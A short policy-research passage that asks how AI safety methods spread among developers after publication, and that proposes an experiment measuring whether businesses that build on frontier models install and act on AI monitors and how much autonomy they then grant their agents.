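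The most useful evidence would be a record of what happens to safety methods after they are published. If several competing developers adopt cheap, effective methods within months, without a law or an incident, adoption follows research. If developers adopt such methods only after a law or customers demand them, adoption needs its own effort. A test for displacement would compare companies' own safety spending before and after a free tool appears. If only cautious developers pay for safeguards and then steadily fall behind, the worry about reckless leaders would be justified.

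A record like this would still leave doubt, because incidents, laws and new methods often arrive together. There are too few frontier developers for a good experiment, but many businesses build products on their models. Researchers could offer one group of these businesses free help installing a monitor, have a large customer require monitoring from a second group, do both for a third and neither for a fourth. They would then count how many businesses in each group act on a monitor's alerts. They should also record how much freedom each business gives its AI agents, since a business that feels safer with a monitor may let its agents do more without approval.
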